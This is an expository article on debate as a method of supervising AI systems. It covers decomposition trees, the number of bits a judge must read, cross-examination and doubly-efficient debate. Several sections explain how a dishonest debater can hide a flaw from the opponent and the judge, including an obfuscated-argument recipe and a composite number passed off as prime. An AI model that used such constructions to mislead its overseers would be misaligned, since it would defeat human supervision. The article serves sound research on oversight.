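# How quickly a debate judge can detect a dishonest debater in a tree of arguments

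## How a debate becomes a search through a tree of claims

AI safety debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which the debaters play each other many times and are rewarded for winning, in the hope that telling the truth will be the winning strategy. Whether telling the truth wins depends on how reliably a false answer loses and how much work it takes to make it lose.

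The debate proposal starts from a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip in a robot's body. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether even a finished answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also have a flaw that somebody has to point out. Debate continues this exchange until the judge can settle the matter. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) gives the same motive, noting that once AI systems match or exceed people at many tasks, people may be unable to efficiently judge what the systems do. Cost is a problem even when a person could do the checking. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that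 drafts contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions, but paying experts to read a whole contract to produce one training label would be far too expensive.

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one line through it, in this case leaving out the beaches, the weather and the price of flights. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, this line is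 evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best.

Later theory makes the two roles unequal. Alice gives an answer and breaks it into sub-claims, and Bob challenges her.

### A small tree, followed to the bottom

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example of how far a dispute can narrow. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, the reviewer objects to one step that calls a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only needs to look up a version number.

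Here is the complete tree for a similar dispute, in which Alice claims that a change to a shop's billing code is safe to merge.

- The new function charges the right amount.
  - It charges nothing for an empty order.
  - It applies discounts before tax.
  - The production servers run version 4 of the rounding library, as the code assumes.
- The rest of the program still works.
  - Every other function passes its inputs in the new order.
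  - No other function relies on the old error message.
  - The existing tests pass.
- The change exposes no customer data.
  - The logs leave out card numbers.
  - Only logged-in users can open the new page.
  - The new database query returns only a user's own orders.

Suppose the servers run version 3 of the rounding library, which makes the charges wrong and the first sub-claim false, and everything else on the list is true. Alice asserts the top claim and offers the three sub-claims in support. Bob picks the first. Alice supports it with the three claims beneath it, and Bob picks the one about the rounding library. The judge looks up the version without reading any of the code, finds that it is 3, and Alice loses.

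The original claim is the root of the tree, and the nine claims that the judge can check directly are its leaves. The width, q, is the number of sub-claims under each claim, here three. The depth, d, is the number of levels below the root, here two. A full tree has q^d leaves, which is 3² = 9 here and would be 59,049 with ten levels of the same width. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls this structure a decomposition tree. Alice doesn't have to write the whole tree before the debate starts, since she can write each set of sub-claims when Bob's choice calls for it. In the debate above, she wrote six of the twelve claims below the root.

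The procedure needs two more parts. The first is the aggregator, the rule that takes the answers to the sub-claims and returns the answer to the claim above them. All parties agree on it before the debate. In the billing tree the aggregator is AND, so a claim is true if all three claims under it are true. For a question about a body of research, it might be a majority vote of the studies. Li and colleagues require a valid aggregator to return the correct answer whenever the answers to the sub-claims are correct. The aggregator may also reject a breakdown whose validity is hard to verify, in which case the debater who proposed it loses at once.

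The second part is the judge. The theory models the judge as an oracle, a term from complexity theory for a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. Alice and Bob can question the oracle, and the rules of the debate can call for questions to it, but neither the debaters nor the rules can use its inner workings to predict an answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also let the oracle stand for other outside information, such as a search result or a sensor reading, so it can cover the version number too. In this simple form, the oracle's answers about leaves are always right. Real judges make mistakes, but the search is easier to understand without them at first.

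The requirement on the aggregator makes the search possible. Alice's answers to the sub-claims must combine into the answer she gave to the claim above them, or she loses for inconsistency. Suppose her answer at the root is false. If all her answers one level down were correct, the aggregator would return the correct answer at the root instead of hers, so at least one of them must be false. The same argument applies to that sub-claim and at every level below it. A false root therefore comes with an unbroken chain of false answers ending at a leaf, where Alice's answer contradicts the judge's. Bob must stay on such a chain. If he chooses a sub-claim that Alice answered correctly, he can end up in a branch where all her answers are true, and she then wins the debate despite her false answer at the root.

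The sub-claims don't have to be yes-or-no claims, and the tree can be far larger than anyone could write down. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and then how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The aggregator is addition. For n-bit numbers, the tree has width 2, depth n and 2^n leaves, of which the judge checks one.

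### What "dishonest" means

L(x) is the correct answer to a question x, and A(x) is the answer Alice gives. In the theory, Alice is dishonest when her answer is false, A(x) ≠ L(x), whatever she believes. A sincere mistake therefore counts as dishonest, and a correct answer that she believes is wrong counts as honest. The definition applies only to her answer at the root of the tree, so a dishonest Alice may answer truthfully almost everywhere else, as she did in the billing example.

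Debate experiments have mostly treated defending the wrong answer as lying, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a liar must believe the claim to be false. The difference matters for the founding hypothesis of debate, stated by Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Carro and colleagues argue that a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one.

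That objection has force when the judge goes by how convincing each side sounds, though much less in the tree, where checking the server refutes a false claim about the library version whether the error was sincere or deliberate. But Alice's state of mind may still matter when Bob decides where to look. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it works), and expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, even if not to refute. If Alice doesn't know which of her sub-claims is false, Bob can't find that knowledge in her activations.

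There is also a practical reason for a definition in terms of truth. Irving and colleagues note that nobody has an a priori definition of honesty to reward. If a trainer rewarded both debaters whenever they seemed honest, the two could collude on statements that are consistent but false. The trainer therefore rewards winning, and researchers have to show that a false answer leads to losing.

### Four things "quickly" can mean

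In this setting, the judge detects a dishonest Alice when a debate ends with her losing. We can measure the effort this takes in debates run, leaf claims judged, bits of transcript read, or computation by the debaters. These measures can differ greatly for the same tree.

A debate is one complete play, from the root to a verdict. If a single play catches a false answer only some of the time, the trainer has to repeat it. Leaf claims judged are the questions that the judge puts to the oracle. In their 2023 definition of a debate protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues record the debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of these questions, but they count only the questions as human work. A query from the judge represents a person answering, while a query from Alice or Bob represents a model predicting what a person would say.

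Even this is not quite the same as the hours people spend judging. Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people need to decide only some of the debates.

The judge's reading is measured separately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. It doesn't count the transcript's length, so the total can be small even for a long transcript if the judge can skip nearly all of it. Writing the transcript counts as debater computation, as does any work Bob does to find a target.

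A protocol can do well on one measure and badly on another, as the billing tree shows. Under the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination, Alice starts by writing out her answers to all thirteen claims, Bob reads them and points to one error, and the judge checks that claim. Bob needs only four bits to identify the claim. The judge reads those bits, Alice's answer to the claim and, if it is not a leaf, her answers to the three claims beneath it, for a total of at most eight bits. There is only one debate, and the judge has to evaluate at most one leaf.

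With ten levels instead of two, the judge's work barely changes. It still involves at most one leaf, with seventeen bits to name the claim and four to check it. But Alice now has to write out 88,573 answers, and Bob has to go through them. Li and colleagues see this as the approach's weakness. The judge needs only a single question, but the running time still grows like q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases.

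Under other rules Alice writes only the sub-claims on the path that Bob chooses. That comes to six in the small tree and thirty in the tree with ten levels, and each debate ends with one leaf for the judge. Each debate then takes little writing and little work from the judge, but Bob needs to know which branch holds the error to catch Alice quickly. If he picks blindly, he reaches the one false leaf of the billing tree in one debate out of nine. Catching Alice then takes nine debates and nine leaf judgments on average, which is no better than having the judge check every leaf once. With one false leaf among 59,049, it takes an average of 59,049 debates, and the judge has to check a leaf in each.

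### Whether anyone can find the flaw

How many debates are needed then depends on what Bob can find out about the tree. He may be able to locate the flaw, for example because he has read the server's settings or can solve each sub-problem himself. If so, he can follow the chain of false answers down to it, and one debate is enough however many leaves the tree has.

Bob may have excellent grounds for thinking that the root is false without knowing which sub-claim is to blame, and Alice may not know either. This is called an obfuscated argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate and its extensions, describes how such an argument undoes the savings from following a single path, because in the worst case exactly one of Alice's answers is wrong and Bob has to check every step.

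Being unable to locate a flaw matters less when a single flaw wouldn't change the conclusion. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano say that a random search can still be trusted if the argument is small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many. The billing tree isn't robust at any level, because its claims are joined by AND and one false leaf is enough to make the conclusion false.

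For comparison, a tree of the same shape could address whether caffeine improves learning in college students, an example from the same post. It would have three lines of evidence with three studies each, and a majority vote at both levels. Alice asserts that all nine studies support the claim. For the conclusion to be false, at least two lines of evidence must fail, and each of those needs at least two bad studies, so at least four of the nine leaves are false. If Bob picks a leaf at random, he has at least a 4/9 chance of finding a false one. This probability depends on what Alice asserts as well as on the voting rule. If she had claimed only the barest majority at both levels, two studies in each of two lines, one bad study among those four would be enough to overturn her conclusion.

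## When the honest debater can point to the lie, one path is enough

If Bob can tell which of Alice's answers are false, he doesn't need to sample, even in an AND tree with a single bad leaf. Whenever Alice answers a claim falsely, she must also answer at least one of its sub-claims falsely, or she loses at once for inconsistency.

At each level, Bob picks a sub-claim that Alice has answered falsely, and after d such choices the judge contradicts her at a leaf. Alice therefore loses in a single debate of d steps, and the judge checks only one leaf. This holds for any width q and any valid aggregator. Doubling the number of levels doubles the length of this debate but squares the number of leaves, from q^d to q^(2d).

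An honest Alice also wins under this procedure if she can work out the correct answers, because her answers combine correctly at every level and the judge agrees with her at whatever leaf Bob chooses. One debate is therefore enough whether Alice is honest or lying, as long as each debater can play the honest side well. This argument does not cover how Bob recognises a false answer or how long that takes him.

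### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how far such debates can reach. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the problems in the class P. If Alice may hand H one statement to check, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins when she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob says next. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", so that a longer debate about a question s decides whether

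∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(s, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is") and Bob those marked ∀ ("for every").

When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with polynomial memory, however long it runs. A textbook theorem puts every PSPACE problem into the form above, so these debates can decide all of them. They can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer could play out all the possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory.

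PSPACE is a large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns and recursion over an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth, such as a decomposition tree. A computer can evaluate the whole tree one branch at a time while storing little more than its current path, though it may need exponential time.

Many arguments are long sequences of steps, which don't look like trees at first. Irving and colleagues handle these by repeatedly halving them. Suppose Alice falsely reports the state of a simulation after 2^20 steps, about a million. She also has to report the state at the halfway point. Everyone agrees on the starting state, so in at least one half, the state at the beginning doesn't lead to the state she reported for the end. Bob picks such a half, Alice reports its midpoint, and they continue. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run.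 This works only for deterministic simulations, where each state has one correct successor.

The theorem concerns optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues conclude that, at least in theory, the models' capacity and people's ability to train them, rather than the judge's supervision, could limit such a system. They presented the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that Bob knows which half is false at every halving.

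### Cross-examination

Halving also requires that the judge can understand the states Alice describes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, that this caused trouble in debates on physics problems. The debaters had little space to explain unfamiliar concepts, and a dishonest debater could exploit the resulting ambiguity.

In one example, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub, and Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this doesn't imply a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. Alice can mean only the ice when Bob attacks the premise, and the ice and air together when he attacks the inference.

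To fix this, Barnes and colleagues let Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, a method they named cross-examination. The copy has no information about which part of the argument Bob later attacked, so it can't adjust its answers accordingly. If its answers are consistent, Bob can attack whichever part they make false; otherwise, he can show the judge the contradiction. They found that, in theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, whose problems may have solutions that are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This result, too, assumes unlimited debaters.

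Questioning copies commits Alice to her whole argument from the start. Later protocols do the same by having her write everything down. In the version that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, as in the billing tree, Bob then names one step he says is faulty, and the judge checks only that step, asking the human oracle at most one question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method in their 2023 protocols for doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater also has to finish in reasonable time.

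A value can be false even if the step that produced it is correct. Alice can compute honestly up to some point, write one wrong value, and then compute honestly from there to the end. Thousands of later values may be false, but each follows correctly from the ones before it, so a judge who checked any of them would find nothing wrong. Bob has to name the step where Alice wrote the wrong value.

### How few bits the judge can read

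In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate. The debate is about the value of a yes-or-no function f on an n-bit input. Both debaters see the whole input and take turns adding bits to a transcript. The judge may read any bit of the input or the transcript, and may choose which bit to read next based on the bits already read. The protocol is valid if, on every input, the debater on the correct side can force the correct verdict however the other one plays. The Debate Query Complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which some valid protocol has a judge who reads at most ℓ bits.

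They bound this number using circuits. A circuit computes f through a network of logic gates, here with two inputs each. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to the output. All logarithms below are base 2.

Suppose Alice claims that the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) outputs 0. An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so she has to point to an input that she says is 0. If she points to the second OR gate, Bob may point to either of that gate's inputs, because an OR gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 0. He picks one that he thinks is 1. The judge reads both pointers and the input bit they lead to, and Alice wins if that bit is 0.

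The same game works on larger circuits, with Alice choosing at the AND gates and Bob at the OR gates. If her claim is true, she can keep the path on gates whose value is 0. Otherwise, Bob can keep it on gates whose value is 1. The judge again follows a single path, reading one bit for each level and one bit of the input, so DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1, which is small for shallow circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted the game from one that Karchmer and Wigderson used to study circuit depth.

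**The size bound.** For deep circuits, cross-examination does better. Alice again claims that the output is 0, but now she writes down a value for every gate in the circuit. Bob replies with the number of one gate. The judge reads this number, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit, including the type of each gate, so the judge can check whether the gate's value follows from its inputs. Bob wins if it doesn't, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

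If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 1 at the output, Bob names the output gate. If she writes 0 instead, Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. At least one such gate must exist, because otherwise all her values would be true, from the input bits up to the output. Naming a gate takes log(size) bits and checking it takes three more, so DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3.

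A function of 1,024 input bits might have a circuit with 2^20 gates and a depth of 1,024 gates. The depth bound is then 1,025 bits. Under cross-examination, Alice writes 1,048,576 values, one for each gate, and the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob points to, one for its value and two for its inputs. If the circuit had twice as many gates, the judge would read only one more bit.

This bound can't be lowered much. A judge who reads ℓ bits has one possible place to look first, two possible places to look second, depending on the first bit, then four, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If f depends on every bit of its input, these places must include all n input bits, because a bit that the judge doesn't read in any debate can't affect the verdict. So DQC(f) is greater than log n. For the circuit above, assuming that its output depends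 on all 1,024 inputs, the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read is from 11 to 23.

Narrowing that gap by raising the lower bound for explicit functions would be hard. A proof that a function in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would imply, by the size bound, that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for such functions is about 5n, so a small improvement in debate theory would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

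### Cross-examining the judge

These results cover functions with circuits small enough to write out. Problems in PSPACE may have no such circuit, but the 2018 theorem gives them a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to that judge's computation. After the original debate, Alice writes out every gate in the circuit that computes the old judge's verdict. Bob names a gate, and a new judge checks it. If the circuit has n^c gates, for some constant c, the new judge reads at most c·log n + 3 bits.

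Repeating the trick doesn't keep reducing the number of bits the judge reads. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit with about 2^ℓ gates, and cross-examining that circuit requires reading ℓ + 3 bits, three more than before.

The converse also holds. A judge who reads at most a·log n bits, for a constant a, can look at only polynomially many places across all possible debates, and the debaters can leave out any round the judge would never read. The judge's behaviour then fits into a lookup table of polynomial size. The functions with a Debate Query Complexity of O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n, are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string, here the lookup table, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

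Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. That figure is somewhat too low, because 20 is about the minimum for a function that depends on all its input bits, and the constant in front of the logarithm can raise the number. If the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, the bound for a million-bit input is about 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

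A judge who picks at random which bits to read gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on all n of its input bits, a randomised judge who is wrong at most a third of the time must read at least log n − 3 bits. For a million-bit input, the lower bound drops from about 20 bits to about 17.

The proof considers two inputs that differ only in their i-th bit but have different correct answers. It builds one transcript in which one debater plays honestly for the first input and the other plays honestly for the second. That transcript could arise from either input, so a judge who never reads the i-th bit can't tell them apart and must give the wrong verdict on one. A judge who can read too few bits fails in this way for most of the input bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that replacing a randomised judge with a deterministic one adds at most about the logarithm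 of the combined length of input and transcript, plus 10, to the number of bits read. In a debate of polynomial length, a judge that read O(log n) bits before the replacement therefore still reads O(log n) bits after it.

### The cost of finding the flaw

All of these bounds assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For DQC(f) to be small, the honest debater must always have a winning move, but DQC(f) doesn't include the computation needed to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

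How much this matters depends on the kind of debate. In the example with 2^20 gates, Bob can find the faulty gate by checking each gate's value against its two inputs. This takes about a million simple checks, which a computer can do almost instantly, and saves the judge from doing them. Having Bob do this work instead of the judge is worthwhile whenever Alice can write out the whole computation and Bob can check each step. If some steps need human judgment, Bob also has to predict what the judge would say about them.

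When the computation is too long to write out, Bob has to choose a path, which can take far more work than the judge's checks. In the debate about counting primes, with numbers of up to 200 bits, the judge has about 200 additions to check and one number to test for primality. Bob, however, must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among n-bit numbers takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is 2^100 here, or about 10^30. Bob could do this count only with unlimited computing power. Without it, he doesn't know which half to choose, even if he has good reason to think the total is wrong.

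Li and colleagues note that finding a flawed sub-claim may be computationally much harder than writing the sub-claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this removes most of the benefit expected from the original theorem. They argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a fast, randomised checker can verify.

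Suppose Bob guesses instead. Alice can overstate the number of primes by one and keep this error in a single half at every split, so that only one number out of 2^200 has a false answer. Bob has an even chance of choosing the right half each time and has to do so 200 times in a row, so he succeeds in one debate out of 2^200 on average. Each debate is as short as it was when Bob knew the answer, but catching Alice now takes an exponential number of debates on average.

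The judge can read very little per debate even when the number of debates is enormous, because the judge is reading the address of a gate. A 20-bit address picks out one gate among 2^20, and if Bob supplies the right one, the judge can ignore the other gates. If Bob doesn't know the address and names gates blindly, he would need 2^20 debates on average in the earlier example, where a single gate is faulty. The judge would read up to 23 bits in each debate, or about 24 million bits in total, which is 23 times as many as Alice wrote.

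For the same reason, the logarithmic bounds don't conflict with Li and colleagues' proof that detection can require on the order of ρ^d queries, where ρ measures how thinly errors can spread over the sub-claims and still change the conclusion. Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, so their total includes the oracle queries Bob makes to find the flaw.

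## When neither debater can locate the lie

Debates about short physics puzzles led to the same difficulty as counting primes among 200-bit numbers. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people, looking for rules that would let a judge who doesn't understand a subject get correct answers from experts who do. A year later, Barnes and Christiano described a dishonest strategy that none of their rule changes had stopped.

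### The physics debates

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful reasoning but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the problem stood in for the AI systems. Bob defended the correct answer, Alice defended a clearly worse one, and each could build an argument and attack the other's. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

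In the earliest debates, the debaters took turns writing short passages of free text. This didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Alice could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or reply with her own question, and the judge would lose track of which objections she had answered.

The researchers then gave the debates a fixed structure. Each side supported its answer with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round covered only one of the disputed claims, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Alice could still make claims that were each true but misleading together, so every round also included the question of which answer those claims really supported. Cross-examination dealt with ambiguous wording. A debater could also stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so the researchers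 deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

Uncertain claims needed separate rules. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, Bob says so, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge favours whichever figure turns out closer to the truth, Alice wins 98 times out of 100 by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the accuracy of the stated probabilities and had debaters maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. They also let debaters make one answer conditional on another. For example, Bob may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. He can now say that the first has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is.

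That rule lets Bob state what he knows, but it doesn't help him work out which claim to attack. Barnes had already run into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal without friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

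By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They published three of these arguments as trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

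This is the judgment of the people who built the trees. They report no win rates, and in the comments on the post they say they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that people can make such arguments about ordinary subjects, but not how often the arguments would defeat a new opponent.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and three further conditions hold:

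- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a naive search is unlikely to find a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so Bob can only say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

These conditions do harm because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. Suppose that Alice's answer is correct and her argument for it is also long, with many steps that all have to be right. A dishonest Bob can say that it contains errors somewhere but that he can't tell where. Alice would like to reply that Bob would have found any error. That may be false, or she may not know whether it is true. She may also know it only from an intuition built on many examples, which she can't convey to the judge.

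Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater thinks is unlikely enough to be flawed that it can be trusted, and the other doesn't. Checking a random step hardly helps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. Accepting whatever Bob can't refute lets obfuscated arguments through, but rejecting whatever Bob doubts means rejecting long honest arguments too.

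Alice can build an obfuscated argument without knowing much. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F", which together prove F. Because F is false, "A implies F" is false exactly when A is true. So one of the two assertions must be false, but nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true.

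Alice then splits each of the two claims again. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, depending on B. She splits "A implies F" in the same way, using a further statement C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each has a 1/4 chance of being the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false. In ordinary language, Alice looks for sub-claims that sound like what an honest debater would say, that would support her answer, and that have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.

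In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues name obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might reach a different result from expanding the whole argument. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the 2020 experiments as a sign that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. Obfuscation arose in the human debates without anyone having to plan it, although trained AI debaters may behave differently.

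### A composite number passed off as prime

Bob's difficulty can be stated exactly using an example from mathematics. A composite number is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and a computer can establish that a number is composite without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of the same idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

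Now suppose x is the product of two secret random primes of 1,024 bits each. Both debaters run the test and learn that x is composite, but Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A composite number always has a factor in this range, so if all ten claims are true, x is prime. When Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. At the bottom of the tree, the interval holds a single number, and the judge can divide x by it to check whether it is a factor.

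Exactly one of the two primes lies below the square root, so exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the intervals up to x, which brings in the other prime.) To catch her, Bob has to choose the interval containing the prime at every level, which would lead him to the prime itself. If he could do this efficiently, he could factor x efficiently. Nobody knows an efficient method for factoring, and the security of the RSA encryption system depends on there being none.

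Alice doesn't know where the prime is either, but she doesn't need to know that to write down ten intervals, which takes almost no work. To refute them, Bob has to solve a problem that is intractable for both of them. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. For this number, the tree has about 10^308 leaves.

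### How often a guess finds the flaw

Suppose Alice's tree has width q and depth d, every aggregator is AND, and exactly one leaf is false. She asserts that every claim in the tree is true, and Bob chooses blindly among the sub-claims at each level.

As long as he is still on the chain of false answers, he picks the next one with probability 1/q. He has to do so d times in a row, so

P(Alice loses) = (1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−d).

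The chance of catching Alice in one debate is q^(−d) wherever she puts the flaw, so it takes q^d debates on average to catch her once. For trees with ten sub-claims under each claim, the numbers are as follows.

| | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of catching Alice in one debate | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Average number of debates to catch her | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
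| Debates for a 95% chance of catching her | about 3,000 | about 3,000,000 |

Guessing is less reliable than having the judge check every leaf once. After 1,000 debates at depth 3, there is still a 37% chance that Bob has missed the flaw every time, because he often returns to leaves he has already tried.

The rate also affects training. At depth 6, Alice wins every debate with a true answer and 999,999 out of a million with a false one, so a trainer who rewards winning gives her almost no reason to prefer the truth.

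If m of the q^d leaves are false, a random path ends at one of them with probability m/q^d, so Bob's chance grows only in proportion to m. Barnes and colleagues described how Alice can keep m small without knowing where her errors are. Suppose the debaters can count the primes in short intervals exactly but can only estimate the number in longer ones. Alice overstates the total by 8. At each split, she estimates the count for both halves, then adjusts the two estimates equally so that they add up to the number she has already claimed. On average, each half gets half of the excess. If there are 1,024 short intervals at the bottom and her estimates are good, about eight of her final counts will be wrong. If Bob chooses a half at random at each of the ten splits, his chance of ending at a wrong count is about 8/1,024, or 1 in 128.

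### Writing out the whole argument

Bob has to guess because the claims are too large for him to assess. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by having Alice write out the entire argument before Bob names a faulty step, as in cross-examination. Alice then cannot obfuscate, because Bob only has to assess single steps that a person could judge.

If a computation that can query an oracle for human judgments can settle the question in T steps, the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the number of oracle queries stays constant as T grows. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Alice can also propose a solution, such as a plan, as long as she writes an argument for it that people could check given enough time.

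Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judges whose answers vary at random. In this version, Alice gives a probability for each answer. In their example, she leaves a study out of a review of caffeine research and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that the study's methods are clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

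The number of ratings in this version grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small shift in the oracle's probabilities can affect the final result. The method therefore saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T. The constants are also very large, and even for K = 1 the published protocol takes about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of ratings grows, but not for planning how many to collect.

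When answers are deterministic, most of the work is writing them out. With q = 10 and d = 6, Alice has to give 1,111,111 answers, counting every level of the tree. Guessing takes far more work, because each debate with random choices takes 60 answers, so the million debates needed on average take 60 million answers and a million judgments instead of one. Barnes and Christiano similarly argued in 2020 that, with enough computing power to check that many steps, the debaters could write out their full proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human checker look for flaws.

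At depth 12, though, Alice would have to write more than a trillion answers. For the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the full argument would be documentation explaining how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Even when an AI system can solve a problem quickly, the full argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a language model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. People cannot judge these shortcuts directly, and a version of the same reasoning that they could check might be about as long as the whole data set.

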